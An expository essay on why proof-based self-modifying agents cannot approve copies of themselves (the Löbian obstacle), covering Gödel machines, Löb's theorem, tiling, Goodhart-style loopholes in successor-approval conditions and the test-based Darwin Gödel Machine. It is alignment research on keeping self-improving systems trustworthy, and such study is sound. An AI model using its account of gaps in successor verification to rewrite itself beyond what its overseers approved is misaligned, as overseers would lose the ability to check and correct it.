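# Why "I never prove false things" fails as a specification of a self-modifying agent, and what has been proposed instead

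## Agents that approve their successors by proof

A self-modifying agent is a program that can change its own code or write another program to act in its place. In either case, the agent that acts next is its successor. A cautious designer might allow such a change only if the agent first finds a mathematical proof that the successor will do no worse than the present version. Schmidhuber (2003) worked out a general design of this kind in *Gödel Machines*.

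A Gödel machine starts with two pieces of software. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs. It generates pairs, each with a program that would rewrite the machine and a candidate proof about that program, until a proof establishes what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem, which is that running the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code alone. (Utility is a number, such as expected total reward, that measures how well things go.) The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher. The proofs start from axioms about the hardware, the initial program, the environment and the rewards. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must pass over any improvement whose worth it cannot prove.

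Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied a close relative that is easier to analyse. Their agent has a default action for every observation, and the default can be as tame as doing nothing. A clever component that nobody fully trusts, the suggester, may propose something better, but it must hand over a proof along with the proposal. Write EU(o, a) for the expected utility of taking action a after observation o, and f(o) for the default action. The proof has to establish

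EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).

A simple verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a; otherwise it takes the default action. The same rule applies when the action is rewriting the agent's own code.

Suppose the proposed action is to install a successor that works the same way, with its own suggester and verifier. The successor's actions will depend on what its suggester manages to prove. To show that installing it is safe, the present agent therefore has to reason about proofs that nobody has found yet.

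### Trusting what one cannot predict

If the successor is very simple, the agent could avoid this problem by working out which action the successor will choose after each possible observation, then checking those actions one at a time. But an agent usually builds a successor to be better at choosing actions, and if it could list the successor's choices in advance, it wouldn't need the successor. In *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Fallenstein and Soares, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) states the general principle that an agent must reason about smarter successors in abstract terms, because if it could predict their actions in detail it would already be as smart as they are. This is called the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

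Chess programmers already rely on programs whose moves they cannot predict. Someone who writes a program that plays better than any human cannot predict its moves unaided. But *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a former wiki on AI alignment, points out that as the programmer grows more confident in the program's strength, they become more sure it will win, even as its next move becomes harder to guess. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know what it would play, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations. From that they concluded, with good reason, that the search was effective and directed at winning rather than losing.

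In a proof, the same restriction governs how the successor's actions may appear. Write s(o′) for whatever action the successor takes after observation o′, with primes on EU and f to mark the successor's own situation. The present agent wants to establish

for every o′: EU′(o′, s(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)).

That line names no particular action. The phrase "for every o′" covers the successor's choice, and the proof must hold whatever that choice is. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare this to a driver who plans a route through an unfamiliar city without planning each step, and leaves the rest to a later self.

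The standard theory of rational choice gives little help here because it assumes an agent that already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Demski and Garrabrant observe that, for such an agent, learning that its future self will act rationally is the same as learning exactly which policy that self will follow, so the Vingean situation does not arise. Proofs are more useful because an agent can prove a general statement without working out its instances.

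That is the main reason so much of the early work concerns agents that demand proof. MIRI calls it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defends them as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. Fallenstein and Soares concede that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world but think it is a natural one for reasoning about source code.

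A long chain of rewrites may also call for great confidence in each step. If each of a thousand successive changes has an independent 99.9 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that all of them are is only about 37 per cent. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* mentions this worry about long sequences of ever more powerful systems, but is mostly sceptical. It argues that a reasoner as good at estimation as a human being would treat the value of building a successor as one more quantity to estimate, and would not go predictably wrong about it. This objection counts against the claim that self-improvement needs proof, but it does not address what a reasoner that does use proof can establish about another one like it.

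The narrower question is usually called tiling, a name from *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013). An agent tiles if it approves the construction of agents much like itself, which approve others in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor. More generally, a property tiles when agents that have it do not choose to remove it from their successors. Research has since moved beyond proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for tiling among agents that maximise expected utility.

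### Theories, proofs and the box

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms and rules for drawing inferences from them. There may be infinitely many axioms, as long as a computer can tell whether a given sentence is one of them. Two theories come up often, Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC. PA has axioms for zero, for the step from each whole number to the next, for addition and multiplication, and for proof by induction. ZFC is a much stronger theory about sets, in which mathematicians can carry out almost all of ordinary mathematics.

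A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The last sentence is the theorem. Checking a proof takes no insight, even when finding it took a great deal, so a short, simple program can catch the suggester's mistakes. This is why Fallenstein and Soares can leave the suggester untrusted.

For an agent to reason about its successor's proofs, its theory must be able to express facts about proofs. PA looks unsuited to this, since its sentences concern nothing but whole numbers. Kurt Gödel's device, from 1931, was to turn sentences into numbers. Give each symbol a code, say 1 for "0" and 2 for "=". The sentence "0 = 0" then becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1. Use these as powers of the first three primes and multiply:

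2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90.

Every whole number factors into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the sentence from 90. A proof is a list of sentences, each with its own number, and the same method encodes the list as a single, very large number. Checking a proof then means calculating whether the number x encodes a list that ends with the sentence numbered y and in which every entry is an axiom or follows from earlier entries. PA can express this calculation using only addition and multiplication.

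Adding "there is a number x such that" in front gives a formula that means a proof of the sentence exists. Logicians call this formula the provability predicate and write it with a box, as □φ, which is read "φ is provable". A subscript names the theory when it might be unclear, as in □_PA φ.

We write PA ⊢ φ to report, from outside PA, that PA proves φ. This is easy to confuse with □φ, which is a sentence of arithmetic that PA may or may not prove. If PA proves φ, it also proves □φ, because someone can write down the proof and compute its number, and PA can verify that the number passes the check. The same reasoning does not lead from □φ back to φ inside PA. The assumption □φ is only that some number passes the check. It does not supply the number, so there is no proof to decode and read. An agent is in much the same position when it expects its successor to act on a proof the agent has not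 seen.

### Consistent and sound

A theory is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. An agent's theory should at least be consistent, because in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction. If the theory is inconsistent, every rewrite has a proof in its favour, and the verifier will accept any such proof that the suggester finds.

A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, because it cannot prove a falsehood such as 0 = 1, but many consistent theories are unsound. A Gödel machine, for example, has axioms about its own hardware. One of Schmidhuber's examples is that a 64-bit register, which keeps the machine's place in its program, goes up by one at each cycle unless it overflows or the program jumps elsewhere. If a fault makes the chip sometimes skip an instruction, this axiom is false. It need not lead to a contradiction,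 and the verifier will accept every proof that uses it, including a proof that some disastrous rewrite is an improvement.

Soundness, then, is what an agent would like to know about its successor. Fallenstein and Soares give the argument for trusting their architecture in a couple of lines. The agent either takes the default action or takes one that it has proved to be at least as good. If what it proves is true, it does at least as well as the default. To run this argument about a successor, the agent needs the step from "the successor has proved it" to "it is so", and it needs that step inside its own theory. In symbols the step is

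□φ → φ.

The literal rendering of "I never prove false things" is the soundness schema, which contains the statement "if φ is provable in the theory, then φ" for each sentence φ. Alfred Tarski showed that a theory like PA has no formula that means "true", so these instances cannot be combined into one statement about all its theorems. By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory of ordinary strength cannot prove the schema about itself. The resulting problem for agents that want to build copies of themselves is called the Löbian obstacle.

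### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, remarked that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people start using it for control. *Why Agent Foundations?* retells the usual illustration, a story about a Soviet nail factory. The number of nails had been a reasonable proxy for useful production, but when planners began rewarding the factory for it, the factory made huge quantities of tiny, useless nails. When they rewarded weight instead, it made lumps of steel.

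For self-trust, the proxy is the formal sentence, □φ → φ or whatever replaces it. The target is trustworthiness, meaning that the successor's conclusions are true and its actions are no worse than the default. Selection takes the place of the factory manager, and it acts on both proofs and successors. The suggester may try enormous numbers of proofs, and the verifier accepts any that pass its check. Only designs that meet the condition get built, and those designs go on to choose the next ones. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a search through a large enough space of possibilities is bound to find some that carry out adversarial strategies. If they are right, a loophole in the condition matters even when no human is trying to exploit it.

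An imperfect proxy need not fail in this way. In a reply beneath *Why Agent Foundations?*, its author argues that if a proxy never differs from the true value by more than ε, maximising it loses at most 2ε of true value, because at worst the proxy is ε too high at the chosen point and ε too low at the best one. The danger lies in proxies that are accurate in familiar cases and far off elsewhere. A formal condition on successors has no such error bound, since a successor either meets it or does not, and one that meets it while reasoning from false axioms could be arbitrarily bad. The essay does hold that some formulations withstand any amount of optimisation pressure. Its example is a radio leak from secure equipment. A clever eavesdropper can still learn something if the leak has zero correlation with the internal signals, but not if it has zero mutual information with them (a measure that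 counts every kind of statistical dependence). Even the right condition can be impossible to verify, however. One commenter objected that nobody could confirm exactly zero mutual information from a finite sample.

Most of the technical literature on proof and self-trust, including Fallenstein and Soares, does not mention Goodhart. Demski and Garrabrant discuss his law right after the Löbian obstacle, but they apply it to a different problem, giving a successor the right goals. Reading the failures of self-trust as Goodhart-style failures is therefore an interpretation, and each case needs an example of a system that meets the formal condition but deserves no trust. If the only trouble is that good agents cannot meet the condition, the result is an impossibility theorem rather than a Goodhart-style failure.

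### Three tests

The proposals for formal self-trust differ so much that comparing them takes a common yardstick. The one used here comes from no single source, and asks of each proposed condition whether

1. a good agent can meet it,
2. it excludes bad agents, and
3. it licenses useful action.

A good agent here is one whose conclusions are true and whose actions are no worse than the default. An agent that demands proof meets a condition only if it can also prove that the condition holds.

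A condition on successors can easily meet any two of these requirements and fail the third. Suppose an agent accepts only a successor whose every action is on a list of moves it has checked beforehand. This keeps out bad successors and allows some useful work, but a good successor that is smarter than its designer will eventually want to do something that isn't on the list. If the successor's code only has to contain the word "safe", good successors can comply and still do their work, but bad ones can comply too. Requiring the successor to always do nothing is easy to satisfy and, if doing nothing really is harmless, safe, but the successor then does no useful work.

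## Why a consistent theory cannot prove that it never proves falsehoods

"I never prove false things" becomes a different formula depending on which false things it is meant to cover. The weakest version covers just one. Let ⊥ stand for a sentence that the theory can refute, such as 0 = 1. Then

□⊥ → ⊥

means that if 0 = 1 is provable, it is true. Since 0 = 1 isn't true, this amounts to ¬□⊥, "there is no proof of 0 = 1", which is the usual way of writing in arithmetic that the theory is consistent.

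The soundness schema covers every sentence φ, one at a time:

□φ → φ.

Consistency is the instance in which φ is ⊥. The strongest version covers a whole family of sentences at once. Let φ(n) be a formula with a gap for a number, such as "n is the sum of four squares". Then

∀n (□φ(n) → φ(n))

means that for every whole number n, if the sentence about n is provable, it is true. *Iterating reflection over intuitionistic arithmetic* (2024) gives the three versions their standard names: consistency, local reflection and uniform reflection.

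### What each version adds

*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, a set of university lecture notes, describes a theory that separates the first version from the second. The theory is PA plus the axiom □_PA ⊥, which means that PA is inconsistent. If PA is sound, this axiom is false, but adding it never leads to a contradiction, as explained below using Gödel's second theorem. The enlarged theory then satisfies the first version because it is consistent, but fails the second because it proves a falsehood.

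Even for a sound theory, the schema is a stronger claim than consistency. Two of its instances are □□⊥ → □⊥ and □⊥ → ⊥. Together they give ¬□□⊥, which means that the theory doesn't prove its own inconsistency. This does not follow from consistency alone. Beklemishev (1995), in *Iterated local reflection versus iterated consistency*, compared the two for sentences of the form "every number passes such-and-such a mechanical check". Adding the schema once to a strong enough theory proves exactly the same sentences of this form as adding consistency once for each whole number: first the consistency of the theory, then the consistency of the theory with that axiom included, and so on.

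The variable in the third version matters because an agent has to prove a statement about its successor that begins "for every observation o′". The schema gives a separate instance for each observation, and a finite proof can use only finitely many instances. Uniform reflection allows the step from "for every n, φ(n) is provable" to "for every n, φ(n)".

Each version implies the one before it, so a theory that cannot prove its own consistency cannot prove the other two either. Löb's theorem shows exactly which instances of the schema a theory can prove.

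### Three facts about provability

The theorem depends on three facts about □, which logicians call the derivability conditions. Here T is the theory, and φ and ψ are any sentences.

- D1. If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- D2. T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3. T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

David Hilbert and Paul Bernays used a more complicated set in 1939, and Martin Löb later reduced it to these three.

D1 holds because any actual proof can be checked within T. D2 holds because joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and adding ψ as the last line gives a proof of ψ, and T can prove that this always works. D3 is D1 turned into a theorem of T itself. Proving it requires carrying out the argument for D1 inside T, which takes about a dozen pages of tedious work, according to the lecture notes.

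D1 starts from a proof of φ, and D3 starts from the claim that such a proof exists. Neither applies just because φ is true, and none of the three conditions is the formula φ → □φ, which would mean that every truth is provable. Forgetting this leads to the most tempting mistake about Löb's theorem.

Predicates other than provability also satisfy the three conditions. The lecture notes give the example "x is the code of a sentence", which has nothing to do with proof. Löb's theorem needs only the conditions, as Arbital's *Löb's theorem* also remarks, so it holds for any predicate that satisfies them. To escape the theorem by redefining "provable", a designer has to give up at least one condition.

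### Löb's theorem

Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H for which PA proves H ↔ □H. Is H provable? Löb answered three years later with a more general result:

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

Since PA proves □H → H, it follows that PA proves H.

The proof resembles Curry's paradox, which can be stated with the sentence "If this sentence is true, Santa Claus exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Then what it claims holds, and since we have supposed it is true, Santa Claus exists. So we have shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. That is exactly what the sentence claims, so the sentence is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists. The same argument works for any other conclusion.

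Nobody can write the Santa Claus sentence in PA, which has no formula that means "true". Löb's proof puts "provable" in its place. It uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ":

L ↔ (□L → φ).

Code numbers make it possible for a sentence to refer to itself. Let B(x) be the formula "if the sentence obtained by putting the number x into the gap of formula number x is provable, then φ". This formula has its own code number, b. Putting b into its gap gives B(b), which refers to the sentence obtained by putting b into the gap of formula number b. That sentence is B(b) itself. So B(b) can serve as L, and T proves the equivalence by calculating the substitution. The diagonal lemma is the general result that any such formula has a sentence of this kind.

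Now assume that T ⊢ □φ → φ. Every line in the table is a theorem of T.

| Line | Theorem of T | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → φ) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | L → (□L → φ) | One direction of line 1 |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | D1, from line 2 |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → φ) | D2, from line 3 |
| 5 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | D2, applied to the right-hand side of line 4 |
| 6 | □L → □□L | D3 |
| 7 | □L → □φ | Lines 5 and 6 |
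| 8 | □φ → φ | The assumption |
| 9 | □L → φ | Lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | L | Line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1 |
| 11 | □L | D1, from line 10 |
| 12 | φ | Lines 9 and 11 |

The first seven lines hold for any φ. They correspond to the part of the Santa Claus argument that begins "Suppose it is true". In English, that supposition led to the conclusion that Santa Claus exists, but here, supposing that L is provable yields only □φ, the statement that φ is provable. Line 8 takes the argument from □φ to φ, and the rest proceeds as in the paradox. PA lacks line 8 when φ is false, and this is the only reason it doesn't prove that Santa Claus exists.

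The converse of the theorem also holds. If T proves φ, then it proves □φ → φ, because an "if" statement holds whenever its second half does. So the provable instances of the schema are exactly those in which φ is a theorem. For example, PA proves "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if PA proves the conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

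The schema is therefore useless for letting the agent rely on proofs it has not seen. The agent's theory justifies such reliance only for conclusions it can already prove without the successor's help.

### Gödel's second theorem

When φ is ⊥, Löb's theorem implies that if T proves □⊥ → ⊥, then T ⊢ ⊥, so T is inconsistent. So no consistent theory that meets the three conditions proves its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Gödel announced it in 1931, more than twenty years before Löb's result, and sketched a proof that used his own self-referring sentence. The two proofs are closely related, because when φ is ⊥, L is equivalent to □L → ⊥, which is the same as ¬□L, and so L becomes Gödel's sentence.

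The theorem also explains why PA with the false axiom □_PA ⊥ is consistent. If adding that axiom led to a contradiction, PA would prove ¬□_PA ⊥, which states PA's own consistency. PA can prove that only if it is inconsistent.

PA comes close to proving its own consistency. Let φ(n) be "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". If n does not encode such a proof, PA can verify this by calculation, so φ(n) is provable. If n does encode one, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including φ(n). PA can formalize this argument, so it proves "for every n, φ(n) is provable". But if PA is consistent, it cannot prove "for every n, φ(n)", which states that PA is consistent. Uniform reflection would allow PA to derive the second statement from the first.

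### A test that admits only inconsistent agents

Suppose a designer decides to screen candidate agents by asking for a proof of consistency. An agent passes if its theory T proves □⊥ → ⊥, and every candidate's theory is strong enough to satisfy the three conditions. If T is consistent, Gödel's theorem guarantees that the proof does not exist, and the candidate fails. If T is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, this one included. For theories of this kind, then,

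T ⊢ □⊥ → ⊥ if and only if T is inconsistent.

The designer has built a filter that lets through nothing except what it was supposed to keep out.

This condition fails the first two of the three tests that a condition on successors should meet, because only bad agents can satisfy it. It does license action, but far too much, since a verifier that relies on an inconsistent theory can be led to accept any rewrite.

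This is both an impossibility theorem and a Goodhart-style failure. Unlike the nail factory's count of nails, a theory's proof of its own consistency never tracked its target. According to the lecture notes, such a proof would be poor evidence of consistency even if a consistent theory could produce one, since every inconsistent theory can produce one too.

The candidate's proof of □⊥ → ⊥ would still be informative, because it would show that the theory is inconsistent. An inspector could follow the twelve lines of Löb's argument, with ⊥ in place of φ, and write out a proof of 0 = 1. Otherwise, the contradiction might have gone undiscovered because its proofs were too long for anyone to find.

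Gödel's theorem concerns whether a theory can prove its own consistency. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, and the theorem allows a designer to ask for that proof instead. But the designer then relies on ZFC, whose consistency neither ZFC nor any weaker theory can prove. A stronger theory could prove it, but as the lecture notes observe, this would hardly reassure someone who already doubted ZFC.

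### A disputed sentence

In *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that a mathematical system cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent, and suggested that this might be a problem for AIs that modify themselves. In 2023 Thoth Hermes, a user of the forum LessWrong, disputed the claim about soundness in a question titled *Why do the Sequences say that Löb's Theorem shows …* ("the Sequences" are Yudkowsky's collected essays from that period). The claim is right if "assert" means "prove every instance of the soundness schema". The thread is useful mainly for seeing how people misread the claim.

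The soundness statement can be true even though Löb's theorem makes it unprovable in PA. This answers the questioner who asked why anyone should trust a theorem about PA if PA itself can't be trusted. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* puts it, everything PA proves about the numbers is true, so each instance of □φ → φ is true as well, though PA can't prove most of them. If PA is sound, it can't prove □⊥ either, so it can neither prove nor disprove its own consistency. Another participant distinguished actual proofs from hypothetical ones. Whenever PA has actually proved φ, it also proves □φ → φ. It lacks this guarantee for proofs that nobody has produced, but the proof of Löb's theorem has been produced.

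What a theory proves about its own soundness is a poor guide to whether it is sound. For example, PA with the false axiom □_PA ⊥ is consistent, but it proves that it is inconsistent, because any contradiction that PA proved would also be a theorem of the larger theory.

People who accept PA usually believe that it is sound, and so they believe something PA cannot prove. In a 1951 lecture quoted in the lecture notes, Gödel explained why people in this position cannot consistently claim that their axioms contain all of mathematics. Anyone who sees that a set of axioms is correct also knows that it is consistent, and that knowledge cannot be derived from the axioms.

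### The outer and inner forms

Much of the confusion in the 2023 thread came from running together two forms of the theorem. The outer form is the one proved above: if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ. It is a fact about T, and it turns one proof into another. The inner form is a single sentence that T itself proves:

□(□φ → φ) → □φ.

The lecture notes derive the inner form from the outer one. Let S be the inner sentence. By the outer form, it is enough to show that T proves □S → S. Suppose □S and the antecedent of S, □(□φ → φ). By D3, the antecedent gives □□(□φ → φ). By D2, this and □S give □□φ. Applying D2 to □(□φ → φ) and □□φ then gives □φ, the consequent of S. Hence T proves □S → S, and therefore S.

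Substituting ⊥ for φ turns the inner form into □¬□⊥ → □⊥, which means that if the theory proves that it is consistent, it is inconsistent. So an agent that reasons in PA can work out for itself that the designer's screening test is backwards. Thoth Hermes made this substitution but ended up with □¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥, which looks harmless, and concluded that nothing was wrong. Another participant pointed out that the second half should be □⊥, the claim that a contradiction is provable.

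Another disagreement was over how much self-trust makes a theory inconsistent. In his answer to the question, Victor Novikov assumed □φ → φ for every φ and used Löb's theorem to show that every sentence is then provable, along with its negation. Thoth Hermes objected that this conclusion seemed to need a theory that could already prove everything. It does not, because Novikov's assumption covers all sentences, so he could apply it to both a sentence A and its negation. The instance for ⊥ alone would have been enough. But an instance such as □(2 + 2 = 4) → 2 + 2 = 4 is harmless because its conclusion is already a theorem.

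### A proof that 2 = 1

It is tempting to compress Löb's theorem into one formula, (□φ → φ) → φ. Yudkowsky set this mistake as a puzzle. The deduction theorem, a standard result in logic, allows anyone who has proved F with the help of a hypothesis H to conclude that H → F is a theorem. Löb's theorem seems to go from □φ → φ to φ, so apparently

(□φ → φ) → φ

is a theorem for every φ. Ordinary logic then yields ¬□φ → φ, which means that every unprovable sentence is true. There is no proof that 2 = 1. Therefore 2 = 1.

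Some readers thought the error was the claim that 2 = 1 has no proof, since proving that claim would amount to proving PA consistent. Larry D'Anna, who solved the puzzle in the comments, replied that this could not be the flaw, because if 2 = 1 had a proof, the conclusion would follow anyway.

The real mistake is in the use of the deduction theorem, which requires a proof of φ in PA with □φ → φ added as a hypothesis. Löb's theorem only turns a proof of □φ → φ in PA into a proof of φ in PA. D'Anna tried to rewrite Löb's proof so that it started from the hypothesis, and found the step where it breaks, which is line 11 in the table. Line 10 would now depend on the hypothesis, and D1 applies only to what PA proves without added hypotheses. The fact that L follows from □φ → φ does not imply that L is provable in PA. Making that inference amounts to using the formula φ → □φ, which is not one of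 the three conditions.

Substituting ⊥ for φ also shows directly that the compressed formula is not a theorem of PA, assuming PA is sound. The formula becomes (□⊥ → ⊥) → ⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥. If PA proved it, PA would prove its own inconsistency, which a sound theory cannot do.

### How far the theorem reaches

One participant in the 2023 thread concluded that □⊥ → ⊥ is only one way of formalising "I trust myself not to prove false things", and that although it fails, another might work if its designer is careful about how one system defers to another. Another participant, Aatu Koskensilta, thought the problem went deeper than an inability to prove things, because a theory that takes its own consistency as an axiom becomes inconsistent too.

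The two remarks are compatible. Löb's theorem applies when □ satisfies all three conditions, when □ refers to the same theory that does the proving, and when that theory proves the implication □φ → φ in unmodified form. The theorem does not apply to a proposal that changes any of these, but the proposal then has to be judged on whether the statement it uses instead still has anything to do with trustworthiness.

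## Why an agent that demands proof cannot approve a copy of itself

Löb's theorem becomes a practical problem when an agent that acts only on proofs considers building another agent that does the same. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out the problem in 2013 for a very simple kind of agent, which has a goal G and a theory T and takes an action b only after finding a proof in T that taking b leads to G. This agent, the parent, is considering building a successor with the same goal, theory and rule.

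Building the successor is itself an action, so the parent needs a proof that it leads to G. From the successor's code the parent can establish, for every action b,

if the successor takes b, then □(b → G).

To finish the proof it needs

if the successor takes b, then b → G.

That line would complete the parent's proof, because G follows once the successor has taken b. The only gap between the two lines is the step from □(b → G) to b → G, which is an instance of the soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, T proves that instance only if it already proves b → G. So the parent would have to prove in advance that every action open to the successor reaches the goal, in which case the successor's choice would hardly matter.

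### Two registers

This problem arises even in a simple task, adapted here from their paper. An agent may write a positive whole number in each of two registers. If the numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12, it earns $20. If it leaves the registers empty, it earns $0. Any other pair costs it $1000.

The answer is 2 and 6, and the parent could write it down itself. But suppose it leaves the choice to a successor, as it would have to if the puzzle were too hard for it. The successor writes x and y only if it has a proof in T of φ(x, y), the statement that x + y = 8 and xy = 12. Without a proof, it leaves the registers empty.

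To show that the successor will never lose $1000, the parent must prove □φ(x, y) → φ(x, y) for every pair. This is easy for 2 and 6, because T can prove φ(2, 6) by calculation, but impossible for 3 and 5. T can prove that φ(3, 5) is false, because 3 × 5 = 15, so the implication amounts to the claim that T has no proof of φ(3, 5). Proving that claim would prove T consistent, which T cannot do. Unless the parent runs the successor's whole search itself, it cannot rule out that the successor will one day find a proof that 3 × 5 = 12 and act on it, so the parent leaves the registers empty and forgoes the $20.

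This case is easy to repair. The successor can add and multiply the two numbers before writing them. Its code then guarantees φ(x, y) directly, and the parent can prove that the successor is safe without mentioning provability. The repair works only if the successor can check a finished answer by calculation. If the successor is deciding whether to build a successor of its own, or if its actions have consequences far into the future, there may be no such check, and a proof may be the only evidence it has.

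### The step that fails

The suggester-verifier agent of Fallenstein and Soares has the same problem in a more general setting. It takes a proposed action a only if it has a proof that a does at least as well as the default f(o). Suppose that a installs a successor of the same design, whose verifier checks proofs in a theory T′, and let s(o′) be what the successor does after its own observation o′. The table gives the argument that the present agent would try to carry out in T.

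| Step | What T has to prove | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | EU(o, a) is the average of EU′(o′, s(o′)) over the possible next observations, weighted by their probabilities | The model of the environment |
| 2 | The same average with the new default f′(o′) in place of s(o′) is at least EU(o, f(o)) | An assumption that the new default is as good as the old one |
| 3 | For every o′, either s(o′) is the new default or T′ proves that s(o′) does at least as well | The successor's code |
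| 4 | If T′ proves that an action does at least as well as the new default, it does | Uniform reflection for T′ |
| 5 | For every o′, EU′(o′, s(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)) | Steps 3 and 4 |
| 6 | EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)) | Steps 1, 2 and 5 |

(The full version of step 1 has an extra term for the chance that something in the environment damages the successor, so that it no longer acts as its code prescribes.)

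Step 4 fails when T′ is T. If T did prove that step, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that every action does at least as well as the new default. The agent would then believe that no policy is worse than the default, which is unacceptable when the default was chosen for its safety.

A parent can still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory, but then each generation can prove less than the last. Adding step 4 to T as an axiom makes T inconsistent and lets an agent justify putting off a task forever (the procrastination paradox).

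So requiring proof rules out bad successors as long as T is sound, but it also rules out good successors that reason as the parent does, and with them most of the useful self-modifications. This is an impossibility result rather than a Goodhart-style failure.

### The Gödel machine's two problems

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can also be described as a suggester-verifier agent. Its default is to remain one, with the same default, so doing nothing counts as rewriting itself into an identical machine. Fallenstein and Soares give two reasons why such a machine gets stuck.

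Step 4 fails when a Gödel machine considers rewriting itself into another Gödel machine with the same theory, because it would need to prove that theory consistent, and it can't. It could accept only machines with weaker theories, a restriction considered undesirable.

The other reason applies even when the proposed rewrite is very simple. Before rewriting itself, the machine must prove the target theorem, which states that rewriting now is better than leaving the code alone. If it leaves the code alone, it keeps searching for proofs in T, so it must prove an upper bound on how well that search could turn out. But it cannot prove that T is consistent. An inconsistent theory proves every target theorem, including the one that recommends the best possible policy, and the search might happen to find that one first. This would be extraordinarily lucky, but the machine must rule it out before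 it can prove that rewriting now is strictly better.

An agent whose default is to do nothing avoids this second problem because it can work out the value of doing nothing. The Gödel machine has the problem because it uses its own future reasoning as the standard of comparison. If its axioms are true, the rewrites it does carry out are improvements, but there may be very few of them.

### Do real systems need proofs?

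Hardly any AI system waits for a proof before it acts. In the register task, an agent that reasons with probabilities would estimate the chance p that the successor writes a wrong pair. If the successor is certain to write something, building it is worth 20(1 − p) − 1000p dollars on average, which is positive as long as p is below about 2 per cent. Any agent reasonably confident that arithmetic is consistent would build it. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, though they add that he did not prove that such agents tile.

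The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes the general case for scepticism in his essay on stable self-improvement on Arbital. He takes the problem to be building an agent that pursues a goal, is willing to modify itself, and very probably still has the goal afterwards. He accepts that an agent cannot formally believe that whatever it believes is true, and he sees why this looks alarming, since an agent without such trust seems to have no reason to value even its own continued existence. He also grants that there are open questions about logical uncertainty (uncertainty about facts that one could in principle work out). But he argues that the value of a successor is just one more quantity to estimate, so an agent that is good enough to redesign itself should also be able to judge whether the redesign is wise.

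One reply is that a system might rewrite its own code well before it could weigh the risks as its designers would have wished. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has called this a competence gap. It gives designers a good reason to study self-modification early, but a weaker reason to study Löb's theorem in particular, because the missing competence might have nothing to do with proofs.

Critics have also pointed out that humans adopt new habits of thought and upgrade the computers they think with, and never seem to have trouble with Löb's theorem. Defenders of the research answered that people don't make billions of changes to themselves in a row, and that someone who did might need formal verification to be confident enough in most of those changes. But more proofs can't reduce the risk that the axioms about the hardware or the environment are false.

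Fallenstein and Soares expect self-improving systems to use formal logic at least when they need very high confidence in some property of a future version's code. They also expect similar problems in systems that don't use proofs. For example, Christiano and others designed a system that uses probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but it turned out to suffer from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. This example is better evidence than an analogy, but the system was designed to have a strong kind of trust in itself, and an ordinary estimator without that self-trust may not have the same problem.

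Work on language models still cites the obstacle. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) lists it among the formal limits on recursive self-improvement and accepts approximate trust in the successor over a bounded period instead. Another way to avoid the obstacle is to keep the top level of the learning algorithm fixed and let only the system underneath grow more capable, so that nothing has to approve a copy of itself. The best-known working system of this kind is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

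### Tests in place of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the idea of a program that rewrites its own code but replaced the proof with a test. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system will help. For example, giving a coding agent a seemingly useful extra tool may only confuse the model that has to use it.

Their system evolves coding agents. Each consists of a language model, which stays the same during a run, and Python code that gives the model its tools and workflow. A run begins with a single agent in an archive. At each step the system chooses a parent from the archive, favoring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The resulting agent then takes the benchmark, starting with ten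 tasks and continuing to more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. This rule helped in the main run, because scores dropped twice along the line that led to the best agent.

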